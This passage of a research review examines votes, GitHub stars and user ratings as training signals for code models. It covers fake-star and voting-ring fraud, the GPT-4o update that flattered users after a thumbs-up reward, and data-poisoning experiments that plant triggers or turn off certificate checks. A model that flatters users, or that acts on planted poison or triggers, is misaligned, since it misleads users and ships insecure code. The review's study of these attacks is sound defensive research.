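Neither team trained a model on a random sample of the same size as the starred code, so their results don't show how much of the harm came from losing data and how much from choosing it by stars. The test problems are also short, self-contained exercises. An unstarred student project may contain more code like this than a popular web framework does, so a star filter might do less harm to a model that works on large projects. Both teams used models that are tiny by current standards, and no later study seems to have tested a star filter directly.

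The OpenCoder pipeline still uses stars to choose between copies. Nearly 75% of its files were exact duplicates, and it kept the copy with the most stars and the latest change. This choice doesn't affect the code when the copies are identical, but the pipeline applies the same rule to near-duplicates, whose code can differ. If someone copies a popular project and repairs its certificate check, the pipeline may treat the two versions of the file as near-duplicates and keep only one, probably the unrepaired version from the popular project.

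Some newer pipelines use a model to assess each file instead. *Seed-Coder* (2025) drops roughly the worst 10% of files this way, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports consistent but modest gains over fixed rules.

### A web filter based partly on upvoted posts

Votes can also affect a model's performance on code by influencing which ordinary web pages it is trained on. The DataComp-LM classifier, whose good examples included upvoted Reddit explanations, has had mixed results on code. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* compares pages chosen by this classifier with pages chosen for variety and pages chosen at random. It measures performance on code by the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte, so lower is better.

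In one comparison, where all the models also trained on the same kind of dedicated code data, the figure was 0.663 for the classifier, 0.656 for variety and 0.665 for random pages. The classifier had the best average on general benchmarks, at 50.5%, against 49.7% for variety and 48.8% for random pages. The classifier seems to discard many pages that contain code, and adding a separate code collection did not fully make up for the loss. The differences are small, and votes were only one ingredient of the classifier, so this is weak evidence about votes.

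### Fifteen million pairs of Stack Exchange answers

The best evidence in favor of votes comes from WorldPM, the preference models that Wang and colleagues trained on forum votes. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, then used RM-Bench to measure how often each copy picked the better of two responses. Guessing would give about 50%. The copy trained on Stack Exchange scored 72.5%, compared with 60.7% for Reddit and 60.9% for Quora. Training on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone raised the score to 75.0%.

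The team then trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They tested the models on questions with checkable answers, including two sets of programming problems. The largest model kept improving on all the tests as it trained on more votes. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on the easier set of programming problems and got worse on the harder one. The smallest model did not improve on any test.

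Wang and colleagues also further trained the two larger models on three smaller sets of more carefully chosen preference pairs. The table shows how accurately the resulting models told correct code from incorrect code on RM-Bench, adjusted for response length and formatting.

| Preference pairs used afterwards | 72B, no votes | 72B, votes first | 7B, no votes | 7B, votes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
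| About 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 60.75% | 69.30% | 57.68% | 60.96% |
| About 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 67.32% | 70.18% | 59.21% | 62.94% |
| About 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 72.15% | 73.46% | 65.35% | 67.76% |

In the top row, training on votes first removed about a fifth of the large model's errors. The model also did better with votes and 7,000 other pairs than with 100,000 other pairs and no votes. This saves money, because careful preference labels are expensive and forum votes are free.

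As the other data grew, the 72-billion-parameter model's gain shrank from 8.6 points to 1.3, and from 8.3 points to 0.1 on a second code test. The 7-billion-parameter model gained between 2 and 4 points on RM-Bench with every set, and with the two larger sets it gained slightly more than the 72-billion-parameter model. Model size therefore mattered a great deal for learning from votes alone, but less consistently once other preference data was available.

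In the Qwen team's training pipeline, starting the preference model's training with votes raised the final answer-writing model's score on an internal coding benchmark from 56.6 to 64.5. The team based this benchmark on one in which an AI model judges the answers, so some of the gain may come from clearer explanations rather than better code.

These results don't show that votes on code are good labels for correct code. Training on votes from mathematics alone worked about as well as training on votes from all of Stack Exchange, so much of what the model learned must be general, such as how to recognise an answer that addresses the question and has no obvious mistakes. This may be why WorldPM improved even though accepted and upvoted Java answers were not reliably free of API misuse.

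Wang and colleagues point out that developers now have accurate automatic rewards for coding, which reduce the need for preference models. A developer who can run a program against good tests doesn't need votes to know whether it passes. Votes are more useful for questions that have no tests, such as which of two explanations is clearer.

### A small model trained only on upvotes

Rosset and colleagues found that a preference model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes agreed with human judges much less often than the same model trained on all six of the team's signals. The judges compared AI-written answers to 500 difficult research questions, with at least three judges for each pair. The model, which had about 220 million parameters, agreed with the majority of judges on 38.3% of pairs when trained only on upvotes and on 66.8% when trained on all six signals.

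Guessing would have given 50%, so the upvote model had learned a preference that often conflicted with the judges'. Between GPT-4 and the weaker ChatGPT, the judges preferred GPT-4 in 94% of pairs, but the upvote model's choice matched theirs only 28% of the time. The model also gave low scores to ChatGPT's answers to Stack Exchange questions, although people preferred those answers to the top-voted human answer 57% of the time.

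The team blames differences in style between human and AI answers, noise in the votes, and the lack of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. Results for different mixtures of signals suggest that style mattered most. Adding answers to related but different questions lowered agreement with the judges to 34.2%. Adding AI-written answers as well raised it to 56.5%. A preference model that steers another AI model has to score AI-written answers, and one trained only on forum posts may score them poorly.

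A model can only learn from votes about differences between answers that people posted. Another test measured the effect of adding irrelevant answers to the training. The model had to find the top-voted answer to a Stack Exchange question among the other answers and about 40 answers to related questions. It scored 1 for ranking the top-voted answer first, one half for second, one third for third, and so on. The upvote model averaged 0.31, and 0.64 after it had also trained on irrelevant answers.

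This study doesn't contradict WorldPM, because the upvote model was less than a sixth of the size of the smallest WorldPM model, which also failed the tests with checkable answers. The study does show that a small model trained on votes may not give sensible scores, even outside security. The questions in the comparison with human judges were not about code.

### Stack Overflow scores as a reward

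A reward is a number that tells a model during training how good its output was. In *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) used Stack Overflow scores to build rewards for a model with 125 million parameters. They trained two reward models on questions about using Python libraries. One predicted an answer's votes divided by the number of answers to the question, and the other compared pairs of answers using a logarithmic grade much like Anthropic's.

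The study can't show whether training on votes improves the code a model writes. The researchers had no good way to evaluate generated code, so they removed every post with a code block. That left about 7,000 training examples of programming advice in plain text.

Training against the first reward raised the model's average reward from 0.126 to 0.187, but its answers became hardly any more similar to those on Stack Overflow. One measure of similarity in meaning rose from 0.948 to 0.949, and one measure of shared words fell from 0.190 to 0.188. These measures are also poor guides to quality, since a good answer can use different words. The researchers marked answers to 100 questions as useful or not, but used the marks to evaluate the measures, not to compare the models.

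Training with the second reward failed, and the model began to produce repeated words and incoherent sentences. The reward model had 95% accuracy on held-out data, but many of its comparisons were between a real answer and one written by the small model, and most of the small model's answers were uninformative or wrong. The reward model may have learned to recognise bad machine-written text without learning much about what makes a human answer good. High accuracy on such pairs doesn't show that a reward will still work when another model optimises for it.

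### Thumbs-up data and a flattering ChatGPT

A much larger case involved private feedback instead of public votes. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

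According to OpenAI, the new reward was useful in some ways, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

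Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called using any thumbs-up data "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

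ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the company was unlikely to be short of ratings. More ratings can average out random mistakes, but they can't correct a preference that most users share. Similarly, users may give a thumbs-up to insecure code because it runs, and a test that only checks whether code runs would pass it too. A developer would need a separate security test to notice, for example, that the model had started turning off certificate checks. The comparison with GPT-4o is only an analogy, because OpenAI's account doesn't cover the security of the model's code.

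### Why votes can help with correctness but not security

A preference model can be more accurate than the votes it learns from. Suppose that correct answers outscore incorrect ones in 60% of pairs and that the model can recognise correct code. If the answers are otherwise alike, the usual preference formula fits the votes best when the gap between their scores is:

gap = ln(share of pairs won / share of pairs lost)

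Here the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, in favor of the correct answer. The model will then score every correct answer above an equivalent incorrect one, even though 40% of its labels were wrong. The wrong labels only made the gap smaller. With 15 million pairs, a model can learn from even a fairly weak tendency among voters.

If secure answers win half of their pairs, the gap is zero, and more data will not create a preference for them. If they win 45%, the gap is about −0.20, and the model will consistently favor the insecure answer when everything else is equal. A developer who generates 64 answers to a question and keeps the highest-scoring one could then select insecure code far more often than voters did.

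The real share for security is unknown, but it could easily be below half. Voters can usually tell whether code runs, but the developers Liu and colleagues tested saw no security difference in most pairs, so voters may often choose for other reasons.

Security may also be harder for a model to learn than other features. Early in its training, WorldPM picked the higher-voted answer 82% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. The second figure rose slowly as the model was trained on more data. Length is obvious in every pair of answers, while a working certificate check may differ from an empty one by a few lines that matter in very few pairs.

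Votes could still help with security indirectly. In WorldPM, training on votes made later training on a few thousand carefully labelled pairs of answers more effective. If some of those pairs compared secure code with insecure code, a model that had learned from votes how to compare answers could learn from the expert labels which code is safe. Nobody seems to have tried this. Training on votes didn't consistently improve WorldPM's 72-billion-parameter model on safety tests, which concern harmful requests, so an improvement in one kind of judgement doesn't automatically carry over to another.

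### The missing security experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared the security of code from models trained with and without a vote or star filter. The closest experiments filter the training data with a security scanner instead.

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) further trained DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 4.4 million Python functions. The code scanner Semgrep flagged 5% of these functions, about a fifth of those for security problems. The team trained a second copy of the model without the flagged functions or those with syntax errors, and had both copies write the same 551,641 functions.

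The share of flagged functions in the output fell from 5.85% to 2.16%. Correctness hardly changed, falling from 51% to 50% on a separate set of programming problems. The filter removed 6% of the training data, compared with 69% for SantaCoder's star filter.

Security improved less than the headline figures suggest. The published counts imply that security problems fell by 45%, from about 5,030 to 2,760, while problems of all kinds fell by 69%. The study used Semgrep both to select the training data and to assess the output, so the second model may partly have learned to avoid patterns that Semgrep recognises. Still, the results are good evidence that removing a small amount of bad code can change what a model writes.

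Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a similar test on 113,811 Python functions, of which a scanner called Bandit flagged about 6%. They compared a model trained on all the functions with one trained only on the unflagged functions, but they used just five prompts, and most of the output was too broken to judge. The only clear difference was that the model trained on all the functions built a database query in a way that lets an attacker insert commands, while the other used the safe method. This is very weak evidence that filtering helps. The researchers describe the functions as coming from popular projects, so selecting for popularity had not kept out everything that Bandit flags.

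Testing how filtering by stars or votes affects the security of a model's code would require at least three training sets: all the code, the code that passes the filter, and a random sample as large as the filtered set. The random sample would separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having less data. Researchers would train a model on each set for the same number of steps and give all the models tasks where an insecure solution is tempting, such as connecting to a server with a bad certificate. They would also need to check that the programs work, because nonsense code can look secure. Several training runs for each set would show how much the results vary by chance.

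The number of programs needed to test a filter depends on how much it changes the share of insecure code. The estimates here assume that a model's output is insecure as often as its training data. In the hand-labelled Java answers from 2019, keeping only accepted answers would have lowered the insecure share from 45.1% to 44.6%. Researchers would need more than 150,000 programs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Weighting answers by score would have raised the insecure share to about 70%, which around 60 programs from each model would be enough to detect. A small experiment could therefore rule out the worst designs, even if it couldn't measure the effect of a mild filter.

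Another test needs no new training. A developer could run a preference model trained on votes on the correctness and security pairs that Liu and colleagues built, and compare the two scores. With 207 security pairs, the security score would have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that usually ranks secure code higher from one that does no better than chance.

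## Vote fraud and fake stars observed on real platforms

Some Stack Overflow users trade upvotes with friends or vote from extra accounts, some GitHub projects buy stars, and Reddit cancels close to two million inauthentic votes a day. Studies of whether votes track security mostly treat votes as honest, if sometimes badly informed, opinions. The known motives for faking votes and stars include status, money and spreading malware. No published case seems to show anyone doing it to get code into a training set, but a pipeline that uses the totals will count the fakes whatever the motive.

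### Six kinds of fraud on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow doesn't publish its fraud cases, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for them on two companion sites where users discuss how the network works. In March 2018 they searched for "voting ring", the usual name for a group whose members vote for one another's posts. They read a random sample of 1,697 of the 8,551 results. Of these, 74 described a way of cheating, which the team sorted into six types.

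| Type | How it works | Signals it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Voting ring | Friends, or one person with several accounts, answer, accept and upvote one another's posts | Score, acceptance, reputation |
| Bounty gaming | An asker offers reputation points for the best answer, then gives them to a friend | Acceptance, reputation |
| Revenge voting | Someone downvotes many posts by a person they are angry with | Score, reputation |
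| Badge hunting | A group downvotes a question and upvotes an answer to it, because the site gives a badge for good answers to bad questions | Score |
| Edit gaming | A user makes pointless edits to other people's posts for 2 points each | Reputation |
| Closing ring | A group gets someone's questions closed | None directly |

Voting rings came up most often, but that is unsurprising given the search term. Two of the researchers searched again in 2020 and found no new types.

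In one case, students from a single university created dozens of accounts. Some accounts asked very poor questions, others answered them with mostly plagiarised text, and the group upvoted the results. A ring like this can fake both an answer's acceptance and its score, which Anthropic's formula for preference pairs would treat as separate evidence.

In another case, a moderator deleted the account of someone in a ring that was "propping up low-quality or incorrect content". This is the closest the study comes to showing that answer quality suffered. The researchers didn't test the code in these posts, and the cheats seem to have wanted points, badges or revenge. Plagiarised code is presumably about as secure as the original, but the ring's votes inflate its score.

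### Why outsiders can't audit the votes

The public copies of Stack Overflow's data leave out who cast each vote. An outsider can see that an answer has 12 upvotes but not whether they came from 12 strangers or 12 of the author's colleagues. The copies also omit the history of votes the site has cancelled. If Stack Overflow bans a user, that person's profile and posts disappear from the data too, which makes it hardest for researchers to study the worst offenders.

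The data does show who asked and answered each question, when, and which answer the asker accepted. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used this to look for rings indirectly. They found 21,072 users who had answered another user's question and had one of their own answered by that same user. They then used a standard algorithm to divide these users into communities whose members interact mainly with one another.

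The most accurate version of this method flagged communities that were cut off from everyone else, had exchanged at least eight answers, and had answered every question within 24 hours. It found 37 communities with a total of 111 users. Another version, which required at least ten answers, all of them accepted, found 29 communities.

The second method looked for sudden jumps in reputation between two copies of the data made three months apart, without considering communities. The average active user gained about 15 points. The loosest setting flagged 20,566 users, and the strictest flagged 1,858, each of whom had gained roughly 2,000 points or more.

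To check both methods, the team looked at flagged users' public profiles, which show when a user lost points because the site cancelled votes. About 60 to 80% of the flagged users had lost points this way. The figure was 73% for the best version of the community method and 87% for the strictest setting of the other method.

These percentages are not fraud rates, because a profile also shows a loss when a voter closes their account and their votes disappear with it. Popular users receive votes from so many people that some of those accounts are likely to close eventually. Among users with a recorded loss, those the second method flagged had lost an average of 147 points out of 19,190, or less than 1%, while those the community method flagged had lost an average of 260 out of 5,501, or about 5%. An established expert can also gain 2,000 points in three months honestly, since that takes only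 about two upvotes a day on old answers.

For comparison, the team checked 100 users whose reputation had grown faster than average, and only 7% had lost points. But that check covered three months, whereas the team downloaded the entire histories of flagged users. A better comparison would use equally popular users who had not been flagged, over the same period.

The study also reports that each method finds nearly 90% of the fraud at its best setting. The two rates can't both hold for all the fraud on the site, because none of the users the team checked had been flagged by both methods. The team based these estimates on small samples of unflagged users.

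A developer could drop every post by the 111 users in the isolated communities and lose only a tiny part of the archive. The larger list from the second method would be a bad filter, because it probably includes many of the site's most productive honest contributors. Neither list would show how many false votes are in the rest of the data.

### Six million suspected fake stars

GitHub stars are easier to audit because GHArchive, a public archive of GitHub activity, records which account starred which project and when. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 using a tool called StarScout, which looks for two patterns.

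StarScout detects two patterns of suspicious starring. The first is an account that stars one project and does almost nothing else on GitHub. The second, called lockstep, is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects at about the same time. StarScout flags a lockstep group only if it involves at least 50 accounts and 10 projects, and each project received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Many strangers may star the same project on the day it launches, but they are very unlikely to do so for ten projects.

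The two patterns matched 6.0 million stars on 26,254 projects, about 4.9 million of them through the lockstep pattern. Some of these projects had probably never bought stars, because accounts that sell stars also star well-known projects. The researchers therefore kept only projects where suspicious stars made up more than 10% of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of the new stars. This left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

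The smaller figure, 1.2% of all stars in the period, is more useful to a developer who wants to know which star counts are inflated. (The paper says that fake stars were at most 1% of the total in every month, which doesn't quite fit its own counts.) The problem was much worse among fast-rising projects. In July 2024, 16.7% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake star campaign. A pipeline that selected recent projects by their growth in stars would therefore pick up far more fakes than the overall share suggests.

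### How well StarScout's suspicions hold up

Nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake, so He and colleagues checked the tool in two indirect ways. They first ran it on a known network of accounts that spread malware, where it found 688 of 847 projects (81%) and 11,903 of 15,672 accounts (76%). This is a good result, but the tool may do worse on sellers who work differently.

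They then looked at how many of the suspected projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025.

| | After StarScout's final filter | Before the final filter | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects no longer on GitHub | 90.4% | 70.1% | 5.0% |
| Accounts no longer on GitHub | 57.1% | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The gap between the first and last columns is strong evidence that StarScout finds something unusual. It doesn't show that every star was fake, because GitHub may have removed a project for malware or pirated software, and owners can delete their own projects. The middle column suggests that the six million stars include many from ordinary users. Of the accounts left after the final filter, 43% were still on GitHub.

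### What the fake stars promoted

He et al. conclude that most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malware. One project with 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected of being fake, looked like a blockchain application but contained hidden code that stole cryptocurrency.

The evidence for the majority is indirect because GHArchive doesn't store the contents of projects. For the 90% that were gone, the team had little more than the names, which commonly included words like "free", "crack", "bot" and "hack". Surviving projects with similar names were often traps for people who wanted pirated software, game cheats or trading bots. It's reasonable to infer that many of the missing projects were too, but the team couldn't inspect them to count how many contained malware.

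The team took a random sample of 299 projects that were still available and had neither reached GitHub's Trending page nor been linked from a published software package. Of these, 31% were spam or phishing, 20% were tutorials or demonstrations, and 15% concerned AI.

The surviving projects may matter more for training than the malware does. About 84% of the suspected projects were active for less than ten days, so a developer who copies GitHub once or twice a year would miss most of them. A tutorial with bought stars can stay online for years, and its short, explained code is the kind a developer might want. He and colleagues didn't test whether this code was secure. Buying stars doesn't make code insecure, but it means the star count, already weak evidence of security, can't be relied on at all.

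Few of the projects were used in other software. Only 229 had links from published packages, and no other package in the same registry depended on about 70% of those packages. A security company that built the detector into its product checked two million lists of components in customers' software and found a match in 283. Faking stars was apparently much easier than faking use by other programmers.

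### Prices, motives and a brief benefit

In July 2024, sellers charged between $0.10 and $2.00 per star. Some users exchange stars instead of paying, and some companies have offered gifts for them. Start-ups want stars to look popular to investors, job seekers want them to make their profiles more impressive, and malware authors want them so that people will trust a download.

He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars attract real ones, using monthly data for each project. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with larger gains of 0.36% and 0.15% over the same two months. From the third month on, projects with more fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones.

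The benefit therefore lasted less than two months. The study can't show that the fake stars caused the later decline, because an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that people lose interest in. The short-lived benefit is discouraging for a buyer who wants human attention, but it does little to protect a training pipeline. A filter such as SantaCoder's five-star minimum counts a fake star like any other for as long as it stays on the project, even if it attracts no real users.

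### Answers that recommended malicious packages

An attacker can also post a harmful answer without faking any votes. In 2024, two security firms reported such cases involving packages on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software.

Sonatype's *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign* describes a Stack Overflow account, about two days old, that told people seeking help with bugs to install "pytoileur", a package unrelated to their questions. The package downloaded Windows programs that could spy on the user and steal cryptocurrency. Its harmful command came after a long blank space that pushed it off the side of the screen, where a reader could easily miss it. The package had 264 downloads in about a day, and Stack Overflow removed the posts, according to SC Media.

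The other attacker took more care. Gelb and Zornstein's *StackExchange Abused to Spread Malicious Python Package That Drains Victims’ Crypto Wallets* describes a detailed answer posted on a Stack Exchange thread with thousands of views about Raydium, a cryptocurrency trading platform that had no official Python library. The answer recommended a package named "Raydium", which secretly installed a second package that stole passwords and wallet contents. One victim lost everything in a cryptocurrency wallet. Vumetric's *Hackers Distributing Malicious Python Packages via Popular Developer Q&A Platform* (2024) reports 2,082 downloads of the campaign's packages, but the number of victims is unknown because download counts can include automated scanners and repeat installations.

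In both cases, the fraud was aimed at human readers. Neither firm reports that the posts received fake votes or a high score, or that anyone tried to influence a model's training. But a model trained on such an answer could learn to recommend the package.

Many of the security checks used on Stack Overflow code would not catch this, because an answer can contain safe code and still name a dangerous package. A scanner that checks only the answer would find nothing wrong. In the Raydium case, the second package was harmless when it appeared on 25 June, and the attacker added the malware on 3 July. Someone who inspected the package in its first week could have honestly considered it safe.

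### Reddit posts written for chatbots

Some marketers now openly use Reddit to try to influence what AI models tell people. OpenAI and Google have agreements to use Reddit's content, and chatbots cite the site often. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) quotes the founder of an agency that creates posts for brands. She said that ChatGPT had cited some of these posts within a day, though Reddit later removed some of the same posts.

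Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators of a forum about supplements and experimental drugs banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said they did so because companies were posting there to shape chatbots' answers.

A citation that appears within a day almost certainly comes from live search, in which a chatbot looks up current pages before it answers, because training a model on new data takes much longer. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) also studied live search in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They simulated short additions to forum pages that AI research tools often retrieve, without posting on the real sites. In a test with questions about supplements, changing one page led the tools to recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

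These cases involve posts rather than votes, but votes may also affect which posts an AI search tool uses. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an audit in which Reddit's own AI search picked highly upvoted comments more often. This is a correlation, and popular comments may also be more relevant to the question. If the votes themselves influence the choice, marketers have a reason to buy them.

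Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports Reddit's figure of nearly two million cancelled votes a day, which shows that vote fraud is common on the site. The figure doesn't show how many of those votes were meant to influence AI answers, or how many false votes Reddit missed. Posts that received false votes could also end up in later training data, whether or not marketers planned it.

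### Cancelled votes and old copies

Stack Overflow runs a daily automated check for users who vote on many of one person's posts within a short time. It cancels those votes, whether up or down, and reverses the resulting reputation changes. Staff can also cancel votes after an investigation. In September 2018, one user lost 1,820 points in a day through such a correction, equivalent to 182 upvotes on answers. When the site deletes an account, it usually removes the account's votes too, but staff can keep them if the person voted a lot.

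Reddit removes cancelled votes from the public total, according to PPC Land. GitHub deletes suspicious accounts and projects, but not always at the same time. He et al. found malicious projects that had lost all their stars but were still online. A filter based on current star counts would reject these projects, but one based on old counts might accept them.

Like later edits to an answer, these corrections don't reach a copy that somebody has already downloaded, so their value for training data depends on how quickly the site makes them. If a developer downloads a new copy every three months, a false vote that the site cancels after one day has about a 1% chance of being in one of those copies, and a vote that lasts two weeks has about a 15% chance. A vote that nobody detects will be in every later copy. Quick automatic correction therefore protects training data fairly well, and most of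 the false votes in a copy are probably ones that the platform never caught.

The Stack Overflow study gives some idea of the delay. Its best method flagged 30 communities in which at least one member had a recorded loss. In 80% of them, a loss occurred while the group was still exchanging answers. The share reached 87% two weeks after the group's last answer and didn't rise over the following two weeks. But some groups may have been active for months, so a loss while the group was active could have come long after the first false vote.

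Cancelling false votes may also leave some of the damage in place. In the news-site experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, false upvotes led other people to add more upvotes. If programming answers attract votes in the same way, cancelling a false upvote a week later would not remove the honest upvotes it attracted.

A pipeline that counts stars from GHArchive will include ones that GitHub has since removed, because the archive keeps its record of a star after GitHub deletes the account behind it. These retained records made StarScout possible. Before each training run, a developer could look up the current score or star count of every item and drop any that have disappeared.

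## Experiments that poison training data through votes and feedback

The vote fraud observed on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Reddit seems mostly meant to influence people. In data poisoning experiments, researchers act as an attacker who wants to change a model, and they measure the effect of the bad data. The results depend heavily on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can vote but not write has to find an existing bad answer to vote for. In most published experiments, the attacker writes training examples and there is no voting.

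### An attacker who can only prompt and vote

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) has the same access as an ordinary chatbot user. They can write prompts and rate the model's replies, but can't write the replies themselves. The developer later trains the model on all users' ratings, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

The attacker first gets the model to produce the unwanted reply some of the time, then upvotes that reply when it appears. The ideal rate is about half, because the attacker can't upvote a reply that never appears, and training has little to strengthen if the model already gives it every time. Zephyr-7B, the study's main model, gave the unwanted reply 68% of the time, and GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time. The study tested GPT-5 only on this step and did not train it on the votes.

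In the coding test, the attacker wanted the model to use a Python setting that turns off certificate checks, with the same effect as the empty Java check. The training set had 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public preference dataset. After training, Zephyr turned off the check in 60% of its open-ended coding answers. When it had to choose between a secure and an insecure version, it chose the insecure one 53% of the time. Hillel and colleagues call this a systematic preference, but 53% is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the open-ended result is better evidence.

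The attack was less effective at teaching the model false facts. It raised the rate at which the model chose a false statement about an invented animal from 5% to as much as 65%, but the model's open-ended answers mostly stayed correct. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of the open-ended answers contained the false claim. It may be easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it something new. Code that skips certificate checks is common online, so Zephyr could presumably already write it before the attack.

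The researchers also varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data, using false financial news instead of code. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

Most of these results came from a training method that uses single replies marked good or bad. With direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies, the model chose the false animal statement in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. The paper describes the two methods' effects as comparable, but direct preference optimisation had a clearly weaker effect, and the researchers did not use it in the coding test. The feedback was simulated, the models were small and open, and the coding test had a single narrow target.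 A company might also limit how much one user's ratings count.

Casting 200 votes on Stack Overflow would not necessarily have the same effect. Each chatbot rating became a separate training example, but a forum vote is added to the other votes on the same post and changes the label only if it moves the total far enough.

### An attacker who corrects the model's code

Some coding assistants also learn from the changes that users make to suggested code. A user who submits a correction both writes part of a training example and marks it as the right answer. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a local copy of an open-source code completion system with a 350-million-parameter model.

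Nine poisoned samples among about 85,000 made the model suggest SSL 3.0, an obsolete predecessor of TLS, in 68.6% of tests. Each test contained a comment that a programmer might write before setting up an encrypted connection. Poisoning 0.1% of the samples raised the rate to 94.8%.

The samples were valid code, so they passed filters for syntax, duplicates and line length. Three methods designed to detect poisoned data also did badly. The method that caught the most inserted material found at most 55% of it and wrongly flagged about 46% of the clean material.

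The effect of a small attack faded quickly. With 0.01% of the samples poisoned in the first of five training rounds, the attack's success rate was 79%. It fell to 32% after one round of clean data and to zero after two. With 1% poisoned, it was still 96% after four clean rounds. An attacker could also restore the effect by poisoning a later round. Retraining on clean data might therefore undo the damage from a few false corrections, but a developer can't assume it will do so after a larger attack.

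### Poisoned preference pairs

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) attacked preference data that came partly from forum votes. They added 3,500 pairs, or 1% of the total, to the Stanford dataset built from Reddit comments. The attacker wrote replies that praised or criticised a company, product or group, and chose which reply in each pair was labelled better.

A preference model trained on this data favored the planted replies over the original popular ones 90% of the time. A model trained on clean data did so 65% of the time, possibly because the planted replies, which an AI model wrote, were well written. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 73%, so the usual test did not reveal the poisoning.

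The researchers then used the preference model to train a language model with 11 billion parameters. The language model wrote 32 replies to each prompt and was trained on the one the preference model scored highest. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. It counted as successful if at least 10% of replies contained the intended mention and that share had grown between rounds. On the Reddit data, four of the six targets received favorable mentions in at least 95% of replies, often when they had nothing to do with the question, which a developer would probably notice.

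The planted pairs in this experiment went straight into the finished dataset, with no false votes cast on Reddit, so they never had to pass the dataset's rules on scores and timing. Insecure code appears in the paper only as a possible extension of the attack.

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data sources for the language model and the preference model could help against poisoning. They had also put planted replies into the language model's training data. When a clean preference model ranked that language model's output, it picked few of the planted mentions in the early stages. A developer who trains a language model on Stack Exchange answers and its preference model on votes from the same site would not have this protection.

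*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with two attacks, one of which is somewhat closer to vote fraud. There, the attacker left the answers unchanged and swapped the "better" and "worse" labels on 5% of the pairs, mostly pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality. On a forum, false votes could probably reverse those pairs most easily. But the attacker also added a trigger phrase to the questions, which someone who can only vote couldn't do.

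When the phrase appeared in a later question, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points and their truthfulness scores fell by 2 to 20. Larger models were not reliably safer.

In the other attack, the attacker rewrote preferred answers to mention a company or political topic. For Llama 3 8B and the car company Tesla, Fu and colleagues fitted this formula:

ln(share of answers with the mention) = 143.37 × poisoned share of pairs − 7.41

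The formula predicts mentions of the target in about 0.25% of answers when 1% of pairs are poisoned, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The measured increase at 3% was 5.6 percentage points. For this model and target, the formula suggests that small amounts of poison have little effect and that each extra percentage point multiplies the effect by about four. The paper, however, concludes that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model.

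### Number or share

The dataset in that test had a fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned pairs rose together. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and giving larger models more clean text. Their attacker could write documents but not vote, and wanted the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

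Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Further training existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger produced a similar pattern. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

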